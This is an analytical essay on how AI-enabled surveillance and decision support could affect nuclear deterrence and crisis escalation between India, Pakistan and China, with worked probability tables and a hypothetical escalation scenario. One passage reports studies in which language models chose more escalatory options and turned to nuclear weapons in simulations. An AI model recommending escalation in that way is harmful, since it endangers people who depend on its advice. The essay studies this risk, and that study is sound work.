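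Finding hidden nuclear forces involves more than using machines to recognise trucks. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, uses the history of American intelligence to argue against the common belief that mobile missiles are safe. It starts with fixed targets, because experts once thought those were impossible to find too. In the 1950s, strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, assumed that the Soviet Union was large and closed enough to keep the location of its bomber bases secret.

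The Air Force already had better information. A programme called Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people who came back from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Analysts combined their answers with wartime German photographs, pictures taken by aircraft flying along the Soviet border and, later, pictures from spy planes and satellites. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this work, complained in 1960 that the institute had looked like "a set of babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences. The intelligence also showed that Soviet bomber crews needed six to eight hours just to load their aircraft, so an attacker did not have to be especially quick.

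Long and Green find a similar pattern in the hunt for mobile weapons. The US Navy's network of undersea microphones alone could not pinpoint a Soviet missile submarine, but it could guide American submarines and aircraft to the approximate area. An American submarine could then trail the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. Ross (2015) recounts in *Article Review 41* that the United States also developed drones and signal-intercepting satellites to map and track missile trucks. Ross admired Long and Green's article but expected critics to object to how often it uses words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe what these systems achieved. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, but they suggest that the same intelligence might matter more against an arsenal smaller than the Soviet one.

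After Operation Sindoor, General Sahni described India's 26 years of records on Pakistani radio and radar emissions, which resemble the archive the United States slowly built up in Long and Green's history. A launcher crew that always calls the same headquarters before it moves, or always refuels at the same depot, reveals itself over the years even if no satellite ever sees it in the open. AI is well suited to searching old records for such habits. But the United States had a superpower's budget, and its enemy's submarines and missile units regularly went on patrol and exercise. Pakistan's longer-range launchers provide analysts with much less data.

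A newer version of the argument gives AI a larger role. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has kept nuclear forces safe. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor able to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork and brought the interceptor's cost down to $100,000, the attacker would run out first instead. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world almost continuously, including its rivals' missile trucks.

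Pimpale is writing about superpowers, and the forecast depends on cost savings that nobody has yet shown in weapons production. India has had trouble keeping even a few imaging satellites in orbit and is far from having such a fleet. China is much closer, so in this region the argument is a bigger worry for India than for Pakistan.

### India's temptation

Clary and Narang brought the debate to South Asia in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019). They argue that India is developing options for a disarming strike on Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, and they reconstruct India's possible reasons for doing so.

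The reasoning starts with terrorism. By one count, India lost more than 30,000 civilians and security personnel to militant violence in thirty years, and Indian governments blame most of it on Pakistan. India has the stronger army, but its leaders have feared that any attack large enough to hurt Pakistan's army would bring a nuclear response. After terrorists killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, the government decided not to use Cold Start, the army's plan for a fast, limited invasion. Three years later Pakistan tested the Nasr missile, which was meant to deter such an invasion.

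India's promise of massive retaliation is hard to believe as a response to a single Nasr, since many people take it to mean destroying Pakistani cities. India could instead respond with one or two of its own weapons, but Pakistan would still have its longer-range missiles and could make the next move. India's remaining option is to attack those missiles. Clary and Narang estimate that Pakistan has perhaps several dozen strategic weapons, the ones that threaten Indian cities, and note that Cold War planners faced vastly more. Such a strike would also be massive, so India could plan for it without changing its published doctrine.

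A plan like this creates pressure to act early. Pakistan would have a reason to fire its longer-range missiles along with the first Nasr, and India would have a reason to strike before Pakistan had fired anything. Clary and Narang think this explains why several senior Indians have wanted to loosen the no-first-use pledge. A government that planned only to hit cities in reply could absorb the first strike and wait.

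Their most important source is Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014. In a 2016 book he described a "gray area" in which India might find it useful to strike first, if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. He also wrote that Pakistan's use of tactical nuclear weapons would free India to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, argued for dropping the no-first-use pledge. Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked in 2016, "why should I bind myself?", though he said he was speaking in a personal capacity.

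Nagal also wrote in 2019 that a policy of first use would require India to be able to detect, identify, track and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, by day and night and in all weather. India was nowhere near that capability then, and much of the present interest in AI concerns whether software can bring it closer.

The table below compares some of India's forces in 2003, when it published its doctrine, with those it had in 2018, using figures that Clary and Narang compiled.

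| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (estimated) | 30–40 | 130–140 |
| Longest-range land-based missile | Prithvi-2 (250 km) | Agni-3 (3,200 km) |
| Land-attack cruise missile | none | BrahMos (300 km) |
| Resolution of best Indian optical satellite | 5.8 m | 0.65 m |
| Resolution of best Indian radar satellite | no satellite | 1 m |
| Range of longest-range drone | 300 km | 1,000 km |

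India had other reasons to want most of these things. It needs the Agni-3 to reach China, and satellites and drones are useful to any army. But Clary and Narang think a state planning only to retaliate against cities would have little use for very accurate short-range missiles. They also describe how the newer sensors could work with such missiles. A drone circling within sight of a suspected weapons store could use its radar to detect any vehicle that left, take a detailed radar image of it on the move, and follow it if it looked like a launcher.

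If India destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's strategic weapons, perhaps five would remain, and Indian missile defences would have to stop all five. India's defence research agency has claimed that its system succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, but Clary and Narang do not believe this. If the system had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, its chance of stopping all five would be about one in three.

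They expected that India would have to use nuclear weapons for such a strike, partly because it could not locate the launchers precisely and a large blast can destroy a launcher without an exact location. Suppose Indian analysts know a truck's position only to within two kilometres, and a conventional warhead wrecks any truck within 50 metres. India would need at least 1,600 conventional warheads to be sure of destroying the truck. If the analysts knew its position to within 50 metres, one would do. Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar, another former commander of the nuclear forces, already thought conventional weapons would be enough. Better tracking strengthens his case, and India's no-first-use pledge does not cover such weapons.

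Clary and Narang nevertheless conclude that India would probably fail. Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft normally fly from four airfields, but in a crisis they could spread out among at least 35 long runways and perhaps dozens of shorter ones. To be confident of destroying them all, India could need nearly 100 warheads, which was most of its stockpile at the time. It would need more for underground stores, because it could not tell which of them held weapons, and Pakistan could add cheap decoy trucks. India's missile defences could not reliably intercept the weapons that survived.

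Clary and Narang do not think this should reassure Pakistan. Its planners cannot see India's war plans, and India's government has not disowned what Menon and the others said. If Pakistan wrongly assumed that it was safe, it could lose its deterrent within hours. So they expect Pakistan, where militants have already attacked sensitive military sites, to build more weapons, move them around more often and send some to sea. India could then face most of the dangers of a disarming strategy with hardly any of the benefits.

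### China's accurate missiles

India has a similar worry about China, though fewer people have written about it. In *Striking Asymmetries*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Tellis (2022) judges nuclear relations between China and India to be fairly stable, but adds that China's shorter-range missiles are becoming accurate enough to threaten the survival of India's nuclear force. Whether they do will depend on how many such missiles China deploys and how well India hides its reserves.

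Better sensors help China with the second condition, and it already has hundreds of surveillance satellites. Most of its DF-26 launchers are probably conventional. But a conventional strike on India's nuclear force would risk the retaliation China wants to avoid, over a border dispute that it has so far managed without such a strike.

Tellis is much less worried about India and Pakistan than Clary and Narang are. He finds high levels of deterrence and crisis stability between the two countries, even though Pakistani-backed terrorism may continue to provoke Indian conventional attacks. All three scholars were looking at largely the same weapons, so they differ mostly in how they judge India's intentions and its chances of success.

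### The case that hidden forces will survive

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue the opposing case in *Foreign Affairs* and, at greater length, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to find, and they think it is particularly well suited to finding missile trucks. The United States already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and it has plenty of photographs for training the software because China parades its launchers through Beijing. Most published models of an attack on these trucks assume that the attacker saturates the search area with nuclear warheads, so an attacker whose software shrank that area would need far fewer.

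Skeptics doubt that AI would find enough weapons for a disarming strike to succeed, even if it found more of them. An attacker would have to locate truck-mounted launchers deep in hostile country, keep track of them, and destroy them within minutes or hours, together with every other part of the enemy's force. An attacker who was 99 per cent sure of the position of each of 40 launchers would have only about a two-in-three chance of being right about all of them. The attacker could not hold a full rehearsal either, because it would look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling an American president that an AI system knew for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk the country on it.

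The defender has cheap ways to add to the attacker's doubts. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, move faster between hiding places, shelter beneath bridges and put netting over roads. The defender can also build decoys or, in a war, attack the satellites. Winter-Levy points out that few of these measures need advanced technology, so a country that is behind in AI can still protect itself. Submarines are even harder to find because they move quietly through an enormous and opaque ocean, and one that escaped could carry enough warheads to make the attack pointless.

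They are equally sceptical about missile defence. AI can predict a missile's path and may help to tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and an enemy who expects to be watched can fake its missile tests to mislead the software. They say the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. They are least certain about hacking into an enemy's nuclear command network. They think it might give an attacker time, but say the attacker would have no safe way to find out beforehand whether the hack worked.

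Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues, in Lalwani's summary, that AI can also help the side that is hiding by finding the best ways to deceive, which would offset some of what better surveillance reveals. A missile brigade might run its own image-recognition software on its decoys and improve them until the software classified them as launchers. It might also plan the decoys' movements and radio calls to match the habits an enemy expected. If Pakistan sent out three convincing decoys with each of 40 launchers, India would have to follow 160 vehicles and, if it could not tell them apart, destroy them all.

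The technical literature gives some support to the idea that AI-enabled surveillance can be fooled. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that neural networks can mistake specially prepared images for something else and report high confidence in the mistake. An adversary can also corrupt the software's training data. They thought machine learning could in principle help to find launchers and submarines, but warned that a disarming strike needs the answers in real time, which is harder than finding a launcher in last week's images. But if the searching side combines its sensors, a decoy has to fool a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once, and an inflatable truck that looks perfect from above may give off no heat or signals. Good decoys are therefore more expensive than the word suggests, though a real launcher is itself "little more than a dressed-up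 tractor-trailer rig", in the words of a 2001 RAND study that Clary and Narang quote.

Geist's argument implies a problem for the defender, because Pakistan cannot find out from India whether its decoys worked. Even if it had hidden its trucks well, one lucky Indian hit could make it fear that it had not.

This argument fits China best, because its submarines, silos, trucks and tunnels are spread across a very large territory and the United States is the only enemy likely to try to destroy them. It fits Pakistan less well, because Pakistan has no nuclear missiles at sea and an attacker could concentrate on trucks and aircraft in a much smaller country. But India's sensors are far behind America's, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even the United States could carry out such an attack.

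Those who expect hidden forces to survive assume that defenders will adapt as fast as attackers improve, but they accept that governments can be slow. On one reading of the evidence, the Soviet navy was late to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the US Navy tracked them better than most people realise. Winter-Levy thinks AI could create similar periods of vulnerability without outsiders noticing, because better software can extract more from images a country already collects. Pakistan can count India's satellites, for example, but it cannot see upgrades to the software that analyses their images.

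### Remarks, purchases and strategy

A separate objection concerns India's intentions. Rajesh Rajagopalan, an Indian scholar of nuclear strategy, replied to Clary and Narang that remarks by retired officials and scattered weapons purchases are not evidence of a strategy. Retired generals write articles to disagree with policy at least as often as to describe it. Nagal's call to abandon the pledge of no first use, for example, would have been unnecessary if India had already abandoned it.

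Clary and Narang anticipated much of this. They concede that readers could treat the statements as personal opinions, but reply that the remarks caused a stir in India and abroad, and that the government did not deny what people were reading into them, though it had every chance to. That silence is weak evidence. A government may say nothing because it agrees, because it wants to keep Pakistan unsure, or because correcting every retired official would be tedious and draw attention to the subject.

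The purchases are ambiguous as well. Clary and Narang considered whether India's weapons scientists might simply be building whatever they can, with little direction from politicians. They thought it unlikely that a poor country with many unmet military needs would keep paying for such precise systems without a purpose. They also considered whether the hints were a bluff to make Pakistan spend money it does not have, but thought this unlikely too, because the bluff would make Pakistan's weapons more dangerous to India. These are reasonable inferences about what a sensible government would do, but they are not documentary evidence, and India's government has published only a summary of its doctrine. Rajagopalan's objection seems right about how little outsiders can prove. It helps less with Pakistan's problem, because Pakistani planners will look at what the missiles and satellites could do,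 and India's government could change its policy much faster than Pakistan could rebuild its forces.

### Where the two views part

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Lieber and Press call mobile forces hard to find, and Clary and Narang doubt that India could disarm Pakistan. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to make launchers and submarines easier to track. All of them expect frightened governments to build and disperse more weapons.

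The two sides disagree first about tracking. A satellite or drone may well spot a missile truck on a given day, but to destroy a force, an attacker has to track nearly every truck for hours while the crews do all they can to hide. Lieber and Press think improvements in sensors since 1991 suggest that this is becoming possible, at least for the strongest states. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect camouflage nets, decoys and bad weather to keep interrupting the tracking.

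They also disagree about cost and speed. Pimpale expects a leader in AI to build sensors and interceptors more cheaply than its rival can build missiles and hiding places. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the hider will usually have the cheaper task. Between India and Pakistan, the answer depends largely on how many satellites and drones India can keep working over Pakistan in a war, and how many good decoys and spare hiding places Pakistan can pay for.

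Better evidence on both points would not settle how many surviving weapons are enough. Many academics hold that a country cannot usefully "win" a nuclear war in which even a tenth of the enemy's weapons get through. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that it is worth preparing to limit the losses. Clary and Narang say that about five surviving Pakistani missiles would normally deter any reasonable Indian leader. If Pakistan's generals believed that too, they could accept heavy losses without firing. If they suspected that India had adopted damage limitation or trusted its missile defences, five would seem far too few.

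## Will AI make crises more dangerous? The two main views

Even if no government in the region could carry out a disarming strike, AI could still change how a crisis unfolds by affecting how soon a government detects enemy movements, how it interprets them and how quickly it reacts. Some analysts expect AI to lead governments to act before they understand events, while others expect it to help them make fewer mistakes about what the enemy is doing. Both groups are mostly discussing software that armies use for conventional war, and neither assumes that AI will control nuclear weapons.

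Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, 2025) define escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict until someone uses nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, inadvertent when a government does not expect its action to cross a line that matters to the enemy, and accidental when it follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Worries about speed and misreading are mostly about inadvertent and accidental escalation.

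### Less time to decide

Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting could leave Indian and Pakistani commanders only seconds to verify a threat. Software might mistake a drone for a cruise missile, or an enemy's false signals might make nonexistent aircraft appear on the screen. One side could then fire, and the other retaliate, before either government knew what had happened. Drones add to the difficulty because they routinely cross the border and it is often unclear who launched them. SIPRI notes that missiles fired between neighbours also arrive quickly, although fallout may make a government hesitate to use nuclear weapons so close to home.

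In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because it gave both sides time to find a political way out. Faster targeting, by contrast, would make military options available sooner and leave diplomats less time. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that senior officers from Pakistan, China and the Netherlands warned at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, that AI is leaving people too little time to judge a situation rationally.

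One reply, which Sethi partly concedes, is that faster analysis can give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will land ten minutes after radar detects it. If analysts need six minutes to identify it, leaders have four minutes to decide. If software identifies it in one minute, they have nine.

The defender can use AI too. In the earlier worked example, AI cut the time from satellite picture to missile strike from 245 minutes to 60. Suppose the defender's own AI cuts the time needed to notice and confirm the danger from 90 minutes to 20. The defender's commanders would then have 40 minutes left to choose a response, down from 155. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up checking more than it speeds up attack, in which case it calms a crisis.

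### Advice that favours action

SIPRI divides decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next, and those that recommend a course of action. Even a system that only describes can influence its user, since a commander may react differently to a truck labelled "hostile launcher" than to one labelled "unidentified vehicle". A system that answers in fluent sentences can also seem more capable than it is.

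Many advanced models do not show how they produced a result, so an officer may not know that a high-confidence recommendation is based on one blurred picture. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. SIPRI adds that even officers who fully understand how a system works may not have time to question its output.

AI advice may also lean towards attack. SIPRI cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes King's College London simulations in which such models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. A simpler reason to expect this is that targeting systems are designed to rank things to hit, so waiting is not among the options they rank.

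SIPRI thinks AI is good at puzzles, such as predicting where a missile will land, but much worse at judging what an enemy government intends. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that early-warning software has to learn from simulated attacks because there have been hardly any real nuclear attacks. Its designers therefore cannot easily tell how it would perform in a real one.

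Horowitz also offers a reason why the danger might pass. People often trust a new technology too much and stop looking for errors. Later, after seeing it fail, they may trust it too little. A commander who trusts a system too much could act on a false alarm, and one who trusts it too little could ignore a correct warning or a correct all-clear. Trust is safest when it matches the system's performance, and armies that have used a system in only one short war have had little chance to develop that kind of trust.

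### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

Militaries often use the same launchers, bases, satellites or command posts for conventional and nuclear war. Analysts call this entanglement. An attacker trying only to win the conventional fight can then damage the enemy's nuclear forces without meaning to, or without knowing it. SIPRI's examples are American satellites that detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

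China's DF-26 poses the same problem for India. If a third of its roughly 300 launchers have a nuclear role, as the Nuclear Notebook assumes, and India attacked ten launchers picked at random, the chance of hitting at least one with a nuclear role would be about 98 per cent. The risk might be much lower if China keeps its nuclear launchers in separate units and India knows which units they are. If India does not know, AI that finds more DF-26s would make India more likely to hit a nuclear launcher by accident.

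Command posts may be entangled too. According to a study that Saalman summarises, China's rocket force takes part in conventional campaigns under joint commands, while nuclear orders probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. But joint theatre command posts are also expected to collect and pass on early-warning information, according to the same study. If India or the United States struck one of these posts to disrupt a conventional campaign, Beijing could be less able to tell whether nuclear missiles were coming.

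In Pakistan, conventional and nuclear forces overlap most clearly at airbases, where a raid on fighters might leave craters that look the same as those from a raid on the nuclear force.

Cyber attacks create a less visible version of the problem. Khan worries about an attack on communications that both conventional and nuclear forces use, or on equipment next to the nuclear network. Leaders who suspected that someone had altered their warning data might choose to act quickly rather than be paralysed. Sethi adds that AI can produce convincing fake videos of a leader making a nuclear threat. A government could probably check such a video by phone if the lines still worked and it believed the person who answered.

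### Precautions that look like preparations

Phua (2026) describes in *AI and Military Decision-Making* how sensible caution can worsen a crisis. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to conclude that an attack is coming. Starting a war over a warning that has a one-in-ten chance of being right would be reckless, but putting troops on alert would be reasonable. A system that issues more warnings and issues them sooner will therefore prompt more precautions before anyone has worked out what the warnings mean.

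The other side sees these precautions and may interpret extra reconnaissance flights as a search for targets, or a deployment meant to keep options open as the first move of an offensive. It then takes precautions of its own, and each government ends up responding partly to the effects of its own earlier moves. Phua's argument is about crises in general, and Phua cites no case in which AI caused this. The argument applies especially to mobile launchers, because a government would send them out of their garrisons both to protect them and to prepare to fire them.

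A hypothetical case shows how these pathways could combine. On the third day of a war, an Indian decision-support system flags a Pakistani rocket battery of four trucks, 40 kilometres from an Indian column. The system calculates a 65 per cent chance that the trucks carry ordinary artillery rockets and a 35 per cent chance that they carry the nuclear-capable Nasr, but the screen shows only the more likely label. The system ranks the battery as the top target and predicts that it will move in 20 minutes. A drone would take 30 minutes to get there for a closer look. The colonel in charge is allowed to attack rocket artillery without asking anyone, and attacks the battery.

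The trucks were Nasr launchers, though their warheads were still in storage. India thinks it has destroyed some artillery. Pakistan's commanders know they lost four of their 24 Nasr launchers soon after sending them out, and conclude that India is hunting their nuclear weapons. As a precaution, they disperse their longer-range missiles and start moving warheads. Indian satellites photograph the convoys. India's planners do not know that the colonel hit Nasr launchers, so they can explain the movement only as preparation for a nuclear attack, and they raise the readiness of their own missiles. The crisis has escalated even though neither side could have disarmed the other and nobody has made a very foolish decision.

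People who expect surveillance to steady a crisis would object that better information could have stopped this chain of events at almost every step. A sharper image might have identified the Nasr, and a drone closer to the front could have arrived in time. A rule requiring Delhi's permission to attack any battery that might be nuclear would also have helped.

They could also point out that a government would still have to make several decisions before using nuclear weapons. SIPRI accepts that a no-first-use pledge and storing warheads apart from missiles slow a government down, and it suggests requiring several people to approve any launch. These restraints exist in the region but are weakening, as India and China now keep some warheads with their missiles. Pakistan has never pledged no first use towards India.

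Recent experience gives the objection some support. SIPRI records several Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones on Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia has not replied with nuclear weapons, although its 2024 doctrine gave more weight to air attacks, including drone attacks, as grounds for nuclear use. But Russia has thousands of warheads and could lose some bombers without fearing for its second-strike capability. A government with 126 land-based launchers might show less restraint after similar losses.

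### Why better surveillance might calm a crisis

Some argue that surveillance steadies a crisis because governments also misjudge each other when they know too little. A leader who cannot see the enemy's missiles has to assume the worst about them. Saalman summarises versions of this argument by several Chinese scholars. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that where nuclear-armed states distrust one another and struggle to guess each other's intentions, more efficient reconnaissance can give decision-makers more credible information. They suggested that AI could also help to verify disarmament.

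In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. Zhang also argued that AI could make reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient, which would help to hold governments to their arms control agreements. That benefit is remote in this region, because China, India and Pakistan have no agreement limiting the size of their arsenals, but more reliable early warning could come sooner.

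Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If a radar and a satellite each gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would give one on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average. AI makes such cross-checks quicker. But they prevent fewer false alarms if the same flawed program interprets data from both sensors, because one mistake can then appear twice and look like confirmation.

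Some Chinese authors go further. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes warfare, Jia and Wang (2020) conclude that AI strengthens great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear stability intact. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) conclude that American military AI is likely to provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes and make crises escalate. The Tsinghua centre has not settled the matter. In July 2026 it introduced a podcast, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), by asking whether AI would strengthen stability or raise the risk of miscalculation.

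The 2018 report was divided as well. Chen and Zhu warned that AI reconnaissance makes China and Russia more afraid for their mobile launchers and puts leaders under more pressure to strike first. They suggested that defenders could deceive the enemy's sensors. But if every country follows that advice, reconnaissance will provide less of the credible information that was supposed to reassure them. For example, a decoy in a garrison would falsely reassure India while the real launcher was in the hills.

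### Launchers in their garrisons

Surveillance would reassure a state most if it reliably showed that the enemy's launchers were staying where they were. If India could see that Pakistan's missile trucks were in their garrisons, it would have less reason to fear an imminent nuclear attack. The same would hold for Pakistan watching India.

The value of that view depends on how often launchers move for other reasons. Suppose India's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that Pakistan is preparing to launch, and know that if it were, it would send its launchers out nine times in ten. The table shows how much a clear picture of launchers on the move would change that estimate, depending on how often Pakistan would send them out as a precaution when it had no plans to launch. The inputs are invented.

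| Trucks sent out as a precaution | India's fear if it sees them in garrison | India's fear if it sees them leave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times in 10 | 3% | 43% |
| 8 times in 10 | 11% | 22% |

In the first row, seeing Pakistan's trucks in garrison almost removes India's fear, but seeing them leave more than doubles it. Better surveillance therefore calms India only while nothing is happening. In the second row, seeing trucks on the road barely changes India's fear, because Pakistan would nearly always have sent them out.

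Whether Pakistan keeps its truck-mounted launchers in garrison or disperses them depends on how safe it thinks they are. Launchers in garrison reassure India, but they are also easy to bomb. If Pakistan's generals believed that Indian targeting had improved, they would want to disperse the launchers early in every crisis, and India's satellites could no longer provide that reassurance. If Pakistan were confident of its second strike, it could leave them where India could count them. Horowitz makes the related prediction that governments confident in their second strike will be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

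Phua's distinction between warning and understanding also applies to satellite images. A satellite may detect every departing launcher, but analysts cannot tell from a photograph of a moving truck whether its commander is hiding, signalling or preparing to fire, or whether a DF-26 carries a nuclear warhead.

The reassurance also goes mostly to states with better surveillance. During a crisis, China, with its much larger satellite fleet, might be able to confirm that India's missile units were quiet, while India could see China's only occasionally.

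### Agreeing to explain

Governments could get more from surveillance if they also talked about what they saw. Khan proposes a dedicated hotline between India and Pakistan for drone incidents, so that each could quickly ask whether a drone that crossed the border belonged to the other. Khan also proposes a joint procedure for explaining, after a clash, which systems had fired, what they had misidentified and which signals were false. Other proposals from Khan are informal limits on cyber attacks near nuclear command networks, and a rule inside each army that automated air defences must get a second confirmation before they widen their list of targets. In Pakistan, *South Asia's AI arms race*, by Hussain and Khan, recommends talks between the two countries on new military technology and agreements on its responsible use.

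These proposals are less ambitious than joint monitoring, in which both governments would look at the same images, but they serve a similar purpose. The colonel's mistake in the hypothetical case would have been less dangerous if India could have told Pakistan within the hour that it thought it was shooting at artillery, and Pakistan had believed it.

A rival might not believe a government that said it was shooting at artillery, because a government planning a disarming strike would say the same. An army would be reluctant to explain a false alarm fully in the middle of a war, because doing so would reveal to the enemy which tricks had worked. Pausing for a second confirmation is easier because each army can do it alone, though an army could lose a radar during the pause if the drones turned out to be real.

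Phua suggests that before acting on an AI-enabled warning, leaders should ask whether the response would be visible, whether they could reverse it, and whether it would commit them or narrow their later choices. By these criteria, calling missile crews back from leave by telephone is better than driving the launchers out of their base.

### What evidence could decide it

Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to judge the effect of AI on strategic stability. Both sides can cite the same case from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely signaled an American missile attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Those who think AI makes crises more dangerous take this as proof that human doubt and a few spare minutes can prevent a war. The other side can reply that a better sensor would not have raised the alarm.

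The view that speed and misreading are the main danger would need evidence from past crises that governments struck, or moved nuclear forces, on information they could have corrected with a little more time, and that AI, not just political pressure or fast aircraft, had taken that time away. A conventional strike that hit nuclear forces by mistake and led the victim to raise its nuclear alert would be strong evidence. The view that surveillance is steadying would need evidence that leaders held back because they could see the enemy's forces were at rest, or dropped a false alarm after checking it against a second source. The 2019 Balakot crisis and the four days of fighting in May 2025 ended without nuclear use, which is compatible with either view, so the useful evidence is what each government saw and when.

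Experiments could test the mechanism more directly. Experienced officers would need to work through the same crisis under the same deadline, with and without AI advice, and some of the advice would need to be wrong. If speed and misreading are the bigger danger, officers with AI would attack more often and catch fewer errors. If better information steadies officers, they would use the time saved to check the advice, and would make fewer mistakes even when some of it was wrong. Simulations in which language models play the leaders do not test this, because they leave out the officer who might refuse. Workshops like the one SIPRI held in Stockholm, where experts from seven nuclear-armed states discussed three scenarios, do not test it either, because what people say in a discussion may differ from what they would do with a missile in the air.

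## Can mobile missile launchers be found and destroyed?

If better surveillance let an enemy destroy mobile missile launchers, Pakistan would lose most of its second-strike capability and India much of its own. A simple probability calculation shows roughly how good the enemy would have to be at finding and destroying them. Air forces have also hunted mobile launchers in at least three wars since 1991, most recently with help from AI, and their results can be compared with the calculation.

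### How good an attacker would have to be

In an example with invented numbers, a country has 50 missile trucks and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five trucks survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.5 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all 50, the enemy would need about a 98.6 per cent chance against each one.

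| Chance of destroying each truck | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 28% |
| 98.6% | 0.7 | 49% | 84% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 91% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 95 per cent would be a great achievement for any air force, and it would halve the expected number of survivors. The attacker would still miss at least one launcher more than nine times in ten. The six-step kill chain described earlier succeeded only 53 per cent of the time when each step worked 90 per cent of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 98.6 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

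If each strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, an attacker who can see a miss and strike again will destroy it 99 times in 100. But a drone or aircraft has to stay close enough to see the result, and a crew with authority to launch and a warhead already fitted to its missile might fire before the second strike.

### Why trucks tend to survive or die together

Multiplying 0.9 by itself 50 times assumes that the outcome for each truck is independent of the others. But real crews follow the same manuals, hide under the same kind of net and take orders from the same headquarters. An attacker who learned how one brigade behaved would know a good deal about the others, and a hiding method that fooled the attacker once would probably work many times.

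Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has an advantage against all the trucks, such as a spy who knows the dispersal plan. It has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each truck with the advantage and an 81 per cent chance without it. The average chance is still 90 per cent, and an average of five trucks still survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.5 per cent to about 30 per cent, because the attacker nearly always destroys all or almost all the trucks when it has the advantage. Without it, an average of nine or ten survive.

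The attacker's government would find this a poor gamble. It would have a 30 per cent chance of complete success and an even chance of facing nine or ten missiles, and it could not be sure beforehand whether its intelligence was good. The defender's government would find the same numbers frightening, because it might have believed its force was safe as long as no enemy could find 50 separate trucks, when the enemy needed to discover only one thing to find them.

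A Ukrainian attack on Russian bombers in 2025 came close to this kind of success. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing the attack, hid small drones in cargo trucks and hit about 40 aircraft. Experts estimate that it may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. Bombers parked in the open are much easier targets than dispersed trucks, but the Russian losses had a common cause, so an average loss rate from earlier raids would not have predicted them.

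AI could make it more likely that a country's mobile launchers are either all found or all missed. Human analysts make different mistakes, so one may spot a launcher under camouflage netting that another missed. If a single program examines every image, netting that hides one launcher from it may hide the whole force. An update that lets the program detect launchers under that netting may then expose them all within hours.

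### Two false targets for each real one

An attacker also has to avoid mistaking other vehicles for launchers. If a country had 50 launchers and 100,000 other trucks, software that spotted 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other trucks would find 49 or 50 launchers and flag 100 ordinary trucks. That is about two false targets for each real one. These invented rates are far better than the 94 per cent accuracy that General Sahni claimed for India's software. In the earlier example, 94 per cent accuracy produced 64 false targets for each launcher.

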